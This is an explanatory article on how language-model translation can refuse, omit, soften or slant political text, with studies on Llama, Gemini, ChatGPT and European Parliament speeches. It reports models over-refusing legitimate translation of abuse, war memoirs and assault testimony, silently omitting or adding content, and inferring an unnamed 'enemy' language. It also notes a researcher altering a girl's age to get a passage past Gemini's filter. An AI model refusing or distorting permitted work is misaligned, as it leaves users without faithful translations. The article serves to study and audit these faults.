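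Neither post gives rates, names the models or shows an original beside its translation. The phrase "US President Biden" suggests that GDELT wrote the posts before he left office in January 2025, so the models are old by now. Because GDELT tried to translate real news on a large scale, the posts are a good list of faults to look for, but they are not evidence of how common those faults are today.

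The faults also don't all favour the same side. An added comment against the Kremlin helps Ukraine, while a refusal to translate reports of discrimination hurts the people who complain of it. Counting both as "bias" would hide which side each one favours.

### Why models refuse

*Translate, then Detect* offers evidence that refusals come from training rather than a lack of ability. The researchers, most of them at Meta, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, with a copy they had trained further on translation examples. Both models translated online comments, many of them abusive, into English. The researchers counted an output as a refusal if a program gave it a probability above 95 per cent of being one.

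Training on translation made the copy refuse less often in every language tested. The copy also translated every comment in a sample of those the original model had apparently refused. Since the copy started out as the same model, the original could probably have translated most of them too. Post-training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and Llama seems to have refused to translate abuse much as it would refuse to write it.

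The program's counts are less reliable for some languages. Human checkers confirmed all the sampled refusals in German and Thai, but only 40 per cent of those in Levantine Arabic. An output that isn't a refusal may still be a softened translation.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the text and the instruction. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested the same Llama model on social media posts. On two collections, the model refused up to 8 per cent of requests when given instructions that included keeping the profanity, and clearly fewer without such instructions. On two tamer collections, it refused at most 4 per cent. Telling a model to preserve the tone can reduce softening but may also increase refusals, at least in a small model with safety training.

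Older models had much lower rates of missing translations on ordinary test sentences. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55 per cent of translations and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12 per cent. The target language also mattered. A content filter blocked the translation of "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Czech but not into Polish.

### A war memoir and a safety filter

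Refusals can also come from a filter outside the model. Merve Tekgürler, a historian at Stanford, found this when translating the 18th-century memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman who spent 11 years as a war captive in Austria. In *LLMs for Translation* (2025), Tekgürler sent the text to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro one sentence at a time, then sent every untranslated sentence again.

| Version of the memoir | Sentences | Untranslated after first attempt | Untranslated after second attempt |
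|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Turkish | 755 | 208 (28%) | 174 (23%) |
| German translation | 1,699 | 363 (21%) | 327 (19%) |

The filter scored each sentence for hate speech, harassment, and dangerous or sexually explicit content, and blocked those that scored too high. The two versions lost similar shares of their sentences, which suggests that the filter blocked them mainly for their content and not because the language was unfamiliar.

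One blocked sentence describes how Osman's captors beat him and sent him to a blacksmith's workshop, where he was put in shackles. The Ottoman word for workshop, *kerhâne*, means "brothel" in modern Turkish, and the filter rated the sentence as sexually explicit. With the filter off, Gemini used the context to translate the word correctly as "forge".

Other blocked sentences were politically and morally important. In one, a speaker accuses a man of violating a young woman, who now fears she is pregnant. Another describes Austrian officers shooting some of their own soldiers for robbing and murdering Muslims. A reader of the incomplete translation would not learn about the murders or the attempt to stop them.

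Developers who use Gemini in their own software can turn these settings off, but doing so didn't unblock every passage. One sexual passage stayed blocked until Tekgürler changed a girl's age from 15 to 20. A ban aimed at abusive material also stopped Gemini from translating a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl says that she was sexually assaulted.

Like softening applied equally to all sides, such a filter can produce slant because it removes the most text from the side with the most violence to report.

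The rates of 19 and 23 per cent come from one memoir and one model that is now several generations old, so they don't apply to current systems. Anyone translating accounts of war or abuse should still check whether a filter is active and what the software does when it blocks a sentence.

### How often models add or omit text

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Tianjin University and Alibaba, found that language models hallucinated, or produced content unfaithful to the source, in 33 to 60 per cent of translations. This figure is often repeated, but it is not the rate in everyday use. The trade publication Slator wrote of high rates "across the board" in *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*.

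The researchers had four models translate about four million English sentences into 11 languages, which gave some 16 million translations. Three other models looked for hallucinations, and professional linguists checked the suspected cases. The linguists confirmed 5,435 failures, about one for every 3,000 translations. The researchers then had 17 models translate the source sentences of these failures. Sixteen of them failed on roughly 33 to 58 per cent, and a small model from ByteDance failed on 84 per cent.

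The test includes only texts on which at least one system has already failed, so it is useful for comparing systems but greatly overstates how often they fail in ordinary use. In the full collection, Wu and colleagues found the highest rate, about 0.24 per cent, among texts of fewer than 50 characters. The rate was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

Their definition also covers only four faults: untranslated text, the wrong language, repetition and invented additions. A reader would notice most of these at once, but might miss an addition that fits the context. For example, a Chinese translation of a sentence about getting a TV box added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The definition doesn't cover omissions, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a translation was complete.

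In the Pali study, Metzger and colleagues did count omissions, and they tested newer models. They selected the 1,203 translations that differed most from three published human versions and had a panel of models judge them. The panel found 169 major errors, of which the largest group, 52, were omissions and cut-off passages. Grok 4.3 produced 48 of these in 1,700 translations, or about 2.8 per cent. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together produced four in 5,100, or less than 0.1 per cent.

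These are minimum figures, because nobody judged the translations that were closer to the human versions, and in a separate check the panel found only two-thirds of the major errors that a human had identified. Even so, the gap between Grok and the others is too large to dismiss. The specific model used can be a better guide to a translation's completeness than any general rate for "AI translation".

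The models also mostly failed on different passages. In 132 of the 150 passages with at least one major error, only one model's translation was found to have one, though the panel hadn't judged every model's version of each passage. Someone who can't read the source may therefore be able to spot a gap by comparing translations from two models. This works less well if both models have learned to avoid the same topics.

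The Pali passages averaged only 42 words. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) notes that models still omit content from very long documents, and *When Do Agents Help?* cites research in which later sentences were translated worse than earlier ones. Neither paper gives an omission rate for full-length articles or speeches, the texts that matter most here, so how often models omit content from them remains unknown.

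Automatic quality scores are a weak check. *M²PO* (2025) found them unstable when a translation covered about 30 to 80 per cent of the source, the range in which partial omissions fall. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection that may provide better tests, with 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs in which professional translators marked the exact words that were unfaithful.

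### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's published rules are more permissive about translation than the refusals might suggest. Its Model Spec distinguishes between producing harmful content and transforming content that the user supplies, as translation does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec its formal framework for model behaviour.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Models may transform "restricted" content, such as dangerous information or sensitive personal data, if the user provides it, but they may not transform sexual content involving minors. OpenAI also said when announcing this version that models may discuss any idea unless doing so would cause significant harm.

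By this standard, refusing to translate a news report about a massacre would be a fault in the model, not company policy. The remaining ban is harder to apply. A child's account of being assaulted is testimony, but the Gemini test shows that a system can misclassify it as pornography.

When Tekgürler studied Google's guidance for Gemini, the company hadn't explained how its safety settings affected translation, even though translation was the first example in its sample code. Some developers also have to obey state censorship, which users can't turn off with safety settings. Users can learn from published rules which refusals to report as faults, but they need to test a system on texts like theirs to see whether it translates them in full.

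## Checking contested names and reversed positions

A translation can include every sentence of the source text and still rename people or places, or reverse what the speaker claims. Either change may take only one word, so checking that no sentence is missing will not reveal it. A reader can find renamed people and places by comparing the translation with a list of contested terms. Reversals need a separate check because they can occur in any sentence.

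### Words without a neutral equivalent

Some words both identify a person and judge him. A writer can condemn someone as a "terrorist" or praise the same person as a "freedom fighter." People who consider an attack terrorism will read "militant" as an evasion, even though it looks like a neutral compromise.

Place names raise the same problem when two sides claim the place. Argentina calls the Falkland Islands the Malvinas, and a text that uses either name seems to take a position on who owns them. A faithful translation normally keeps the name the author used, for the same reason that a translator shouldn't turn "the Tripartite Aggression" into "the Suez Canal Crisis".

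This rule is harder to apply when a name is ordinary in one language and unusual in the other. Israeli officials and many other Hebrew speakers call the West Bank *Yehuda ve-Shomron*, "Judea and Samaria". In English, people who use that name mostly support Israel's claim to the territory. Translating it literally therefore keeps the speaker's words but may make the speaker sound more ideological than in Hebrew. "The West Bank" sounds as ordinary as the original, but readers won't see a choice of words that may have been deliberate.

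The Arabic *shahid* raises a similar problem. Arabic media commonly use it for people killed in a conflict, but the usual English translation, "martyr", sounds like praise. No English word is both as respectful and as ordinary, so whoever checks the translation has to decide whether to lose the respect or the ordinariness.

### Fixing a list of terms in advance

An auditor should make these decisions before seeing any translations. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the terms that a model got wrong, or to accept "militant" because the model used it. This invented list is for translations into English:

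| Term in the source text | Accept | Count as a change | Side the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew *Yehuda ve-Shomron* | Judea and Samaria | the West Bank | Palestinians |
| Arabic *quwwat al-ihtilal* | occupation forces | Israeli forces | Israel |
| Russian *spetsialnaya voyennaya operatsiya* | special military operation | invasion | Ukraine |
| Ukrainian *okupanty* | occupiers | Russian troops | Russia |
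| Chinese *Taiwan dangju* | Taiwan authorities | Taiwan's government | Taiwan |

The list needs terms from both sides of each dispute. A model that always chooses the customary English name would change both "Judea and Samaria" and "occupation forces", and those changes favour opposite sides. If the list contained only the Israeli term, this behaviour would look like slant against Israel. The Taiwan row has a term from only one side and needs a counterpart from Taipei.

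Two figures summarise the result:

change rate = (*a* + *b*) / *n*

lean = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of times that listed terms occur, *a* is the number of changes that favour one side and *b* is the number that favour the other. Suppose listed terms occur 400 times, and a model makes 60 changes that favour the Palestinians and 20 that favour Israel. The change rate is 20 per cent and the lean is 10 per cent. A model that made 40 changes in each direction would be just as unfaithful but not slanted, with a change rate of 20 per cent and a lean of zero.

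Counting each term once per article is better than counting every use. A model that uses "the West Bank" in the first paragraph will probably repeat it, so the repetitions are not independent observations.

A program can search for the listed terms, but a person has to judge the results. "Terrorist" inside a quotation is the quoted speaker's word, not the newspaper's, and some changes are deliberate, for example when a newsroom's style rules require a certain name. A simple search can also miss terms in Hebrew, because Hebrew attaches prepositions to the following word.

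The list can also go into the model's instructions, but the auditor then has to check whether the model follows it. *ETHICA-MT*, by Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, offers a framework for testing both a model's default behavior and whether it can follow a specified ethical approach to translation.

### Translation between Hebrew and English

The best direct evidence on contested terms comes from the Hebrew-English study that found the opposite leanings mentioned earlier. In *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026) had ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translate politically sensitive texts in both directions. They compared the translations with the source texts, including how the models handled "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria".

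ChatGPT-4 moderated texts towards the left when translating into English and leaned right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the source.

ChatGPT-4 may have used the phrases most typical of the language it was writing. This is more plausible than a simple preference for one side, which should have slanted its translations the same way in both directions. "The West Bank" is the usual name in English, and *Yehuda ve-Shomron* is common in Hebrew. "Militant" has no exact everyday match in Hebrew, so a translator has to choose between words such as *lohem* (fighter), *hamush* (armed man) and *mehabel* (terrorist), the last of which is common in Israeli news.

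This is the same tendency towards typical phrasing that may explain why translations lose extremes of politeness, though it remains a hypothesis. Levit and colleagues also discuss the difficulty of Hebrew as a low-resource language, one with comparatively little training text. A model trained on less Hebrew may have learned fewer alternatives to the most common word.

Whatever the cause, a leaning that reverses with the direction of translation misleads readers on both sides, because each group would get foreign texts that sound more like its own newspapers. English speakers would see less of how Israelis describe the conflict, and Israelis less of how outsiders describe it.

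Developers have since replaced all three models, so the study is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how current systems behave. Since two of the models stayed closer to the source on the same task, the leaning was not an unavoidable result of translating between these languages.

Asscher's *The ideological manipulation of Hebrew literature in English translation* compared Hebrew literary works with translations published in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and found that human translators also toned down historically and ethically charged material for a largely Jewish readership. A user who asks a model for an English version, by contrast, usually doesn't specify an audience.

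### Related evidence on China and Ukraine

The closest tests of the vocabulary for Taiwan and Ukraine cover writing and analysis, not translation. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese to ask American and Chinese models to write about 60 political issues. On issues related to China, particularly sovereignty and human rights, the language of the prompt affected the bias more than the model's country of origin did. On American governance and foreign policy, the model's origin was the better predictor.

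As with the rewriting experiment, the effect may be weaker in translation, but it gives auditors a reason to vary the language of the instruction. A user in Taipei might ask in Chinese for an English translation of a speech, and a user in London might make the same request in English. An auditor should check whether both translations use the same names.

In the study of a civil-society document mentioned earlier, Oleg Smirnov of Microsoft used an English source text both times and changed only the language of the prompts. In discussing Ukraine, *We're Cooked!* nevertheless cites the study as evidence about translation.

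In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected President Zelensky. He asked the model to translate the statement, analyse its political meaning and describe the signatories, in one conversation in Russian and another in Ukrainian. His findings concern the analyses.

The model's analysis in Russian described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while its analysis in Ukrainian described them as a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" that restrained power from below. The two analyses contained largely the same facts but differed in their evaluation of them.

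Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so one conversation per language can't show how much of this difference came from the language. Even a reliable difference would not mean the translations differed, because a model could translate "civil society representatives" accurately and then describe the same people as a quasi-elite when asked for its analysis.

### How a translation reverses a statement

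Reversals often come from grammar, without any political cause. *XNLIeu* (2024), which describes a set of test sentences in Basque, reports that machine translation turned the English sentence "No, I live off campus" into "I don't live off campus". The "No" answered an earlier question, but the system treated it as part of the statement.

Arabic can cause the opposite problem, because a word that normally means "no" sometimes strengthens a statement. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) examined translated tweets about mental health. One writer said that they really wanted to commit suicide, but the system translated this as really not wanting to. It made this error in every case where the negative word strengthened the statement, and the English was always fluent. In a witness's statement, such an error could turn an admission into a denial.

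Recent translation software still makes such errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined benchmarks, sets of test questions for AI models, that the translation service DeepL had translated from English into 20 European languages. These are three of their examples:

| English | Translation | What changed |
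|---|---|---|
| in conformity without resolve | Slovenian for "in accordance with the decision" | "Without" became "with" |
| Not wrong, Wrong | Slovenian for "Not wrong, not wrong" | A moral condemnation became approval |
| Wrong | French *Faux* | A moral judgement became a factual one |

The French error would be easy to miss in a political text. A speaker who calls an invasion wrong condemns it, while *faux* suggests that a claim about it is untrue. Neither word contains a negation, so checking for missing or added "not"s would not catch the error.

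Asking a language model to find the errors helps only partly. When Thellmann and colleagues compared automatic checkers with professional linguists on 225 translated items in nine languages, GPT-5.2 did best but located only 44 per cent of the passages the linguists had marked. Some of the shortfall came from disagreement about where an error begins and ends. GPT-5.2 agreed with the linguists far more often on whether an item contained any error, but a reader who knows only that an item contains an error still doesn't know which sentence to distrust.

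These examples come from dedicated translation systems or general test questions, so they show how reversals happen but not how often current chatbots make them in political texts. The GDELT Project reports that the Kremlin statements came out praising Ukraine. That would be a different kind of reversal, because misread grammar is unlikely to produce praise.

A manual check can focus on the parts of a sentence where a small error matters most. These include negations, words such as "without" and "deny", the subject and object of each verb, and expressions of approval or blame. For each sentence, the reviewer writes down who supports or opposes what, first from the source and then from the translation. Ideally, two people should do this separately, as with ratings of tone.

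### Testing whether positions shift

In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) developed a way to test for such changes across many texts. They use two standard statistical tests to see whether translation systematically shifts stance, the position a text takes for or against something.

One is McNemar's test, which compares each text with its own translation and uses only those that changed sides:

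χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of texts that changed from in favour to against, and *c* is the number that changed the other way. If translation errors are equally likely in either direction, the result will exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model translates 1,000 statements, of which 500 are in favour of a policy. These are two possible results:

| From in favour to against | From against to in favour | In favour after translation | χ² |
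|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 500 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 475 | 11.4 |

In the first case, the 80 reversals cancel out, so the test detects no shift. The second case has fewer reversals but clear evidence of a leaning. An auditor therefore has to report the number of changes along with the test result, as with contested terms.

The other test, the two-proportion Z-test, compares only the totals, here 50 per cent in favour before translation and 47.5 per cent after. It gives 1.1, well below the usual threshold of 1.96, so it would miss the leaning that McNemar's test detects. It treats the two sets as unrelated, so it does not account for most statements keeping their position.

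To check their method, Shafiabadi and Yvon deliberately distorted translations by different amounts and confirmed that the test results changed. They then evaluated twelve multilingual models, none of which reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested.

A model fails this standard if it shifts opinions in even one direction of translation, and a large enough sample can reveal even a small shift, so failing doesn't mean that the models distort stance often or in every direction. Testing many language pairs also requires a stricter threshold. With ten pairs and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a model with no leaning would fail at least once about 40 per cent of the time.

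Even so, the result is another reason not to rely on quality scores. Shafiabadi and Yvon point out that measures such as BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, prioritize surface similarity. Every word of "The minister did order the attack" also appears in "The minister did not order the attack," which means the opposite.

Cultural distance may make shifts more likely. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) reports that translation by language models and other systems can change the category a text belongs to, particularly in culturally sensitive areas, so an auditor who tests only weather reports and product descriptions could underestimate the problem.

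### Why survey translations need checking

Reversed statements also affect research on the politics of AI. Researchers often translate English survey questions by machine and then compare a model's answers across languages. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, warn that systems may translate some parties less well than others, and that translation errors can change the stance of the questions. If "Taxes should not rise" loses its "not", a model that answers consistently will appear to take opposite positions in the two languages.

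Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how much the translation matters. They gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. Each model answered each statement four times, with one statement per request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

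Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five changed order in Spanish or French compared with English, with the more left-wing model becoming the more right-wing one. Some of these models were very close to begin with. The researchers then replaced the questionnaire's official translations with independent machine translations. Differences between languages remained, but some individual results changed.

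Translation errors therefore don't explain the whole difference between languages, but they can affect a claim about one model in one language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study that found very few differences across five Western European languages when it used statements from voting advice websites, so the choice of questionnaire matters too. These findings don't measure how models translate political speech, but they show why researchers need to check the Spanish questions before concluding that a model is "more left-wing in Spanish".

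### Translating for an unnamed enemy

A model can also make a political judgement when the text it translates has no political content. In *We're Cooked!*, researchers asked eight models to translate English recipes but did not name the target language. They referred instead to an "aggressor", an "enemy", a "coloniser" or, as a neutral comparison, a "neighbour". They wrote the requests in 17 languages and used recipes for either a national dish or plain pancakes.

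The safest response would have been to ask which language the user meant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this most often, but in many of the 15,680 responses the models chose a language without asking. Russian was the most common choice apart from English. All eight models chose it for requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani. They also chose Arabic for requests in Hebrew and Spanish for requests in Portuguese.

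Russian was the most common choice for almost every combination of model and wording, including requests about a "neighbour", so the preference for it is not simply a judgement about who the enemy is. At least four of the 17 languages come from former Soviet countries, where Russian is a likely guess whether the wording is neutral or hostile. Hostile words did change some choices. Mistral Large, for example, translated some Spanish and Portuguese requests into Russian when they mentioned an "aggressor", although neither Spain nor Portugal borders Russia.

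The models also differed in whether they explained their choice. The paper's abstract describes the Chinese models as resolving conflicts silently, but its detailed results don't support this for all of them. Kimi K3, DeepSeek v4 Flash and GLM-5 often gave reasons, mostly about conflict, while Qwen 3.7 Plus seldom did. GPT-5 and Claude tended to give vague reasons.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than the large number of responses suggests. The researchers tested only 1,568 combinations of request and model, repeating each ten times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical. GPT-4o classified the responses. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and did not test the differences statistically.

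The experiment shows that models make political inferences nobody requested when they decide which language "the enemy" speaks. It does not show slanted wording, because a pancake recipe can be translated faithfully into Russian, Arabic or Spanish. A user can prevent the mistake by naming the target language, but contested terms in a political text still need the list.

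## Which speakers are translated worse, and why

A system could translate one party's speeches less accurately than those of its rivals. This would affect a whole group of speakers, whereas a contested name or a missing "not" affects one sentence. A reader can't detect this from a single speech. Detecting it requires speeches by many politicians from known parties, with human translations for comparison.

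The European Parliament publishes such material. Lerner and Yvon (2025) used it in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, which they believe is the first study to look for political bias in language models through translation.

### The speeches and the models

Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups that bring together similar national parties. Lerner and Yvon matched debates from 2009 to 2011 sentence by sentence in 21 languages and recorded each speaker's group. They tested on the 23,386 sentences from 2011, whose speakers came from eight groups, counting members without a group as one.

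Five models each translated every sentence from each of the 21 languages into the other 20, giving 420 language pairs and nearly ten million translations per model. The models were Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

Most of these translations don't start from the speaker's own words. For a speech given in German, the model works from the original only in the 20 language pairs that translate from German. In the other 400, it works from a human translation, and 20 of those pairs translate the speech back into German. If the Parliament's translators softened a speech, their softened version counts as correct in the test.

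### Two quality scores

Sentence BLEU applies BLEU, the word-matching measure, to one sentence at a time. It runs from 0 to 100, counts shared words and shared runs of up to four words, and penalises translations that are too short. Take "The government had the protesters gunned down" as the reference for the invented German sentence, and ignore punctuation:

| Translation | Words found in the reference | Word pairs found in the reference |
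|---|---|---|
| The government used force against the protesters. | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Demonstrators were gunned down on government orders. | 3 of 7 | 1 of 6 |

The softened version matches the reference better than the faithful one, so an auditor can't use BLEU to check whether a translation kept the force of an accusation.

COMET is a program trained on human ratings of translations. It takes in the source text, the translation and a reference translation, and estimates how good the translation is. It can treat "demonstrators" and "protesters" as nearly the same in meaning. But because it is trained, it may score some kinds of text less reliably than others, and it doesn't explain its scores.

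### Ranking the groups with a Borda count

Neither score allows a fair comparison across all languages. The larger Llama model averaged about 41 on sentence BLEU when translating into English and about 17 into Finnish, but this doesn't mean its Finnish translations are less than half as good. Finnish puts much of its grammar into word endings, and BLEU counts the whole word as wrong if the ending is wrong.

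Lerner and Yvon therefore used a Borda count, a method first proposed for elections. For each language pair, they ranked the eight groups by average score. The lowest got 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to 7. A group's result is its average over all pairs:

*B*(*g*) = (1/420) Σₚ *n*ₚ(*g*)

Here *n*ₚ(*g*) is the number of groups that scored lower than group *g* in language pair *p*. If a group's rank varied at random from pair to pair, it would average (0 + 1 + … + 7)/8 = 3.5, which is the value for a fair model.

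These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the groups placed roughly from left to right:

| Group | Borda count, COMET | Borda count, sentence BLEU | Sentence BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 0.34 | 1.06 | 39.76 |
| Social Democrats | 5.47 | 5.08 | 41.59 |
| Greens | 1.06 | 3.81 | 39.90 |
| Liberals | 5.16 | 4.73 | 41.12 |
| Centre-right | 5.81 | 4.65 | 41.31 |
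| Conservatives | 4.32 | 3.33 | 40.07 |
| Eurosceptics | 3.44 | 3.33 | 41.54 |
| Non-attached | 2.40 | 2.00 | 39.78 |

On COMET, the radical left averaged 0.34 points. Any place above last earned at least one point, so the group must have come last in at least two-thirds of the language pairs. The centre-right and the Social Democrats were usually near the top. The non-attached members, many of them from the far right, averaged 2.40.

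The large groups on both sides of the centre did well, while the radical left and the non-attached members did badly on both scores with all five models, so the pattern isn't a lean to the left or to the right. "Outsiders do worse" is only a rough description, because the Eurosceptics, who are also outsiders in the Parliament, came close to 3.5.

The result for the Greens depends on the metric. COMET puts them second from last, at 1.06, while BLEU puts them at 3.81, slightly above the fair value. By average BLEU, the Greens rank first of the eight groups in translations into Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Latvian and Lithuanian. Either COMET detects faults in the translations of Green speeches that BLEU misses, or it underrates something about those speeches. Deciding between these explanations would require human ratings.

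### How large the gaps are

A Borda count uses only the order of the groups' scores, so a group that comes last by a hundredth of a point in every language pair gets the same 0 as one that comes last by ten points.

The gaps in raw scores are modest. Translations into English scored 39.76 for speeches by the radical left and 41.59 for those by the Social Democrats, a difference of less than 5 per cent. The gap between these two groups ranged from 0.45 points for translations into Estonian to 3.15 for those into Portuguese. A reader who compared one speech from each group would probably not notice differences of this size.

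The source language affects translation quality far more than the speaker's party does, so it is the first place to look for unequal treatment in a multilingual debate. When the larger Llama model translated the same speeches into English, it scored 48.7 from the Spanish versions and 33.2 from the Lithuanian ones. That gap is more than eight times the gap between the radical left and the Social Democrats. English was the easiest language to translate from for all five models, and Lithuanian was the hardest for nearly all of them.

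### What else could explain the gaps

Topic is the most obvious alternative explanation. If one group talks more about fisheries law and another about human rights, the first group's speeches may be harder to translate for reasons unrelated to politics. Lerner and Yvon controlled for topic, using the parliamentary committee concerned as a proxy. For the larger Llama model, the speaker's group still had a significant effect on COMET scores in 411 of 420 language pairs and on BLEU scores in 288. A similar check showed that the original language of the speech did not explain the effect either.

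These checks are useful but coarse. Two speeches under the same committee can be about very different topics, and the committee label doesn't reflect style. A speaker who uses sarcasm, slogans and unusual comparisons is harder to translate than one who uses routine parliamentary phrases, and speakers from small opposition groups may have more reason to speak that way. The human translators may also have translated such passages more freely, which would lower the BLEU score of an accurate machine translation.

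The number of language pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all 420 pairs contain the same 23,386 sentences. If the radical left's sentences from 2011 happened to be hard to translate, they would be hard in most of the pairs, and a model with no political leaning could still repeatedly translate them worst. For the same reason, the close agreement between models (the Borda counts of the two Llama models correlate at 0.98) may come from the texts as much as from a shared bias. A second set of speeches from other years would be a better check than more languages.

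The speeches are also old, and the models are modest by current standards. Llama's translations improved between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the pattern barely changed, so a larger model won't necessarily remove it. These debates may have been in the models' training data, but exact copies of the reference were rare, at 0.2 per cent for the larger Qwen model. No human judged the translations, and Lerner and Yvon say that human judgements should confirm the results before anybody acts on them.

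### Lower quality is not yet slant

If the radical left's speeches really do get worse translations, its speakers would sound less competent than their opponents. That would put them at a disadvantage even if the errors favoured neither side.

The errors may also change the positions these speakers express. An auditor could check this by running Shafiabadi and Yvon's test for reversed positions on each group's speeches separately.

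Unequal translation quality can matter even without slant. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, a public consultation, used automatic translation to let citizens debate across languages. Lerner and Yvon urge extreme caution about such uses.

### Perplexity

A model may translate some parties worse because their way of speaking is less familiar to it. Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to a model:

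PPL(*t*) = 2^(−log₂ *P*(*t*) / *L*)

*P*(*t*) is the probability the model gives to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. *L* is the number of words. (In practice the model counts fragments of words.) Here is an invented example with three words each:

| Text | Probability of each word | Probability of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
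| We welcome dialogue | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1/64 | 4 |
| We denounce dialogue | 1/2, 1/32, 1/8 | 1/512 | 8 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A single unlikely verb can double the figure. High perplexity therefore shows only that the model gave the text's words a low probability, not that it disapproves of the text.

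In their 2026 study, which also warns about machine-translated surveys, Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity on the same parliamentary sentences and compared it with the translation results. They did this for each model in two versions, before post-training and after it. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in order of translation quality:

| Group | Perplexity before post-training | Perplexity after post-training | Borda count, COMET |
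|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 19.7 | 22.7 | 0.34 |
| Greens | 21.0 | 24.4 | 1.06 |
| Non-attached | 21.7 | 25.2 | 2.40 |
| Eurosceptics | 17.9 | 20.5 | 3.44 |
| Conservatives | 21.6 | 24.9 | 4.32 |
| Liberals | 20.6 | 23.8 | 5.16 |
| Social Democrats | 17.7 | 20.4 | 5.47 |
| Centre-right | 17.8 | 20.4 | 5.81 |

Familiarity explains the top of the translation-quality ranking better than the bottom. The two best-translated groups have the lowest perplexity, meaning their speeches are the most predictable to the model. But the radical left, whose speeches the model translates worst, has lower perplexity than the Liberals, whose speeches it translates well.

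Across models, the link between perplexity and translation quality is moderate to strong. When the model was also given the source sentence, perplexity's correlation with the COMET ranking ranged from −0.64 to −0.95, and with the BLEU ranking from −0.52 to −0.83. The correlations are negative because higher perplexity goes with worse translation. With only eight groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Six of the ten COMET correlations and two of the ten BLEU correlations reach that size.

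### The case for pretraining

Post-training, which follows the initial pretraining, raises the perplexity of every group in the table but leaves their order almost unchanged. For the Llama and Qwen models, the correlation between the pretrained and post-trained versions is 0.99. Lerner and Yvon conclude that political unfairness comes from pretraining and that later training hardly affects it.

In *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, a French version of their work, Lerner and Yvon argue that developers can easily adjust biases from post-training, because they can train a model to give a certain answer to a certain question. Biases from pretraining seem harder to change. If pretraining is why some speakers are translated worse, the fault would be hard to repair.

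Perplexity also needs no translations, so the researchers could extend the comparison to party manifestos and national parliaments, covering 37 languages in all. In most of these languages, predictability differed significantly between parties. For manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five families of parties from 0 to 4, so each family would average 2 under a fair model. Social democratic parties scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

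These broader results don't fully match those from the European Parliament. The radical left came last in the translation test, but in the manifestos, socialist and other left parties scored between 1.5 and 2.2, close to the fair value for most models. In the Portuguese parliament, the Socialists were the most predictable party for the larger Llama model, as expected, but the small left-wing party Livre and the conservative CDS were slightly less predictable than the far-right Chega. The disadvantage seems more general for nationalist parties than for the radical left.

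The argument for pretraining is also incomplete, because only the post-trained models translated anything. The parties rank in the same order of perplexity before and after post-training, but post-training could still have changed the translations. For example, a model could learn to soften a speech during post-training even if the speech's perplexity stayed the same.

### The case for post-training

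Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach the opposite conclusion about a different bias. They compared seven small open models, four from Chinese developers and three from Western ones, before and after post-training. They gave the models short descriptions of invented conflicts between two real countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and had them choose which country had acted more justifiably, or less justifiably.

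The researchers swapped the roles and the order of the countries so that a habit of picking the first name wouldn't count as a preference. They measured bias as the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities:

bias = ln *P*(A) − ln *P*(B)

A value of 0 means no preference, and 3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

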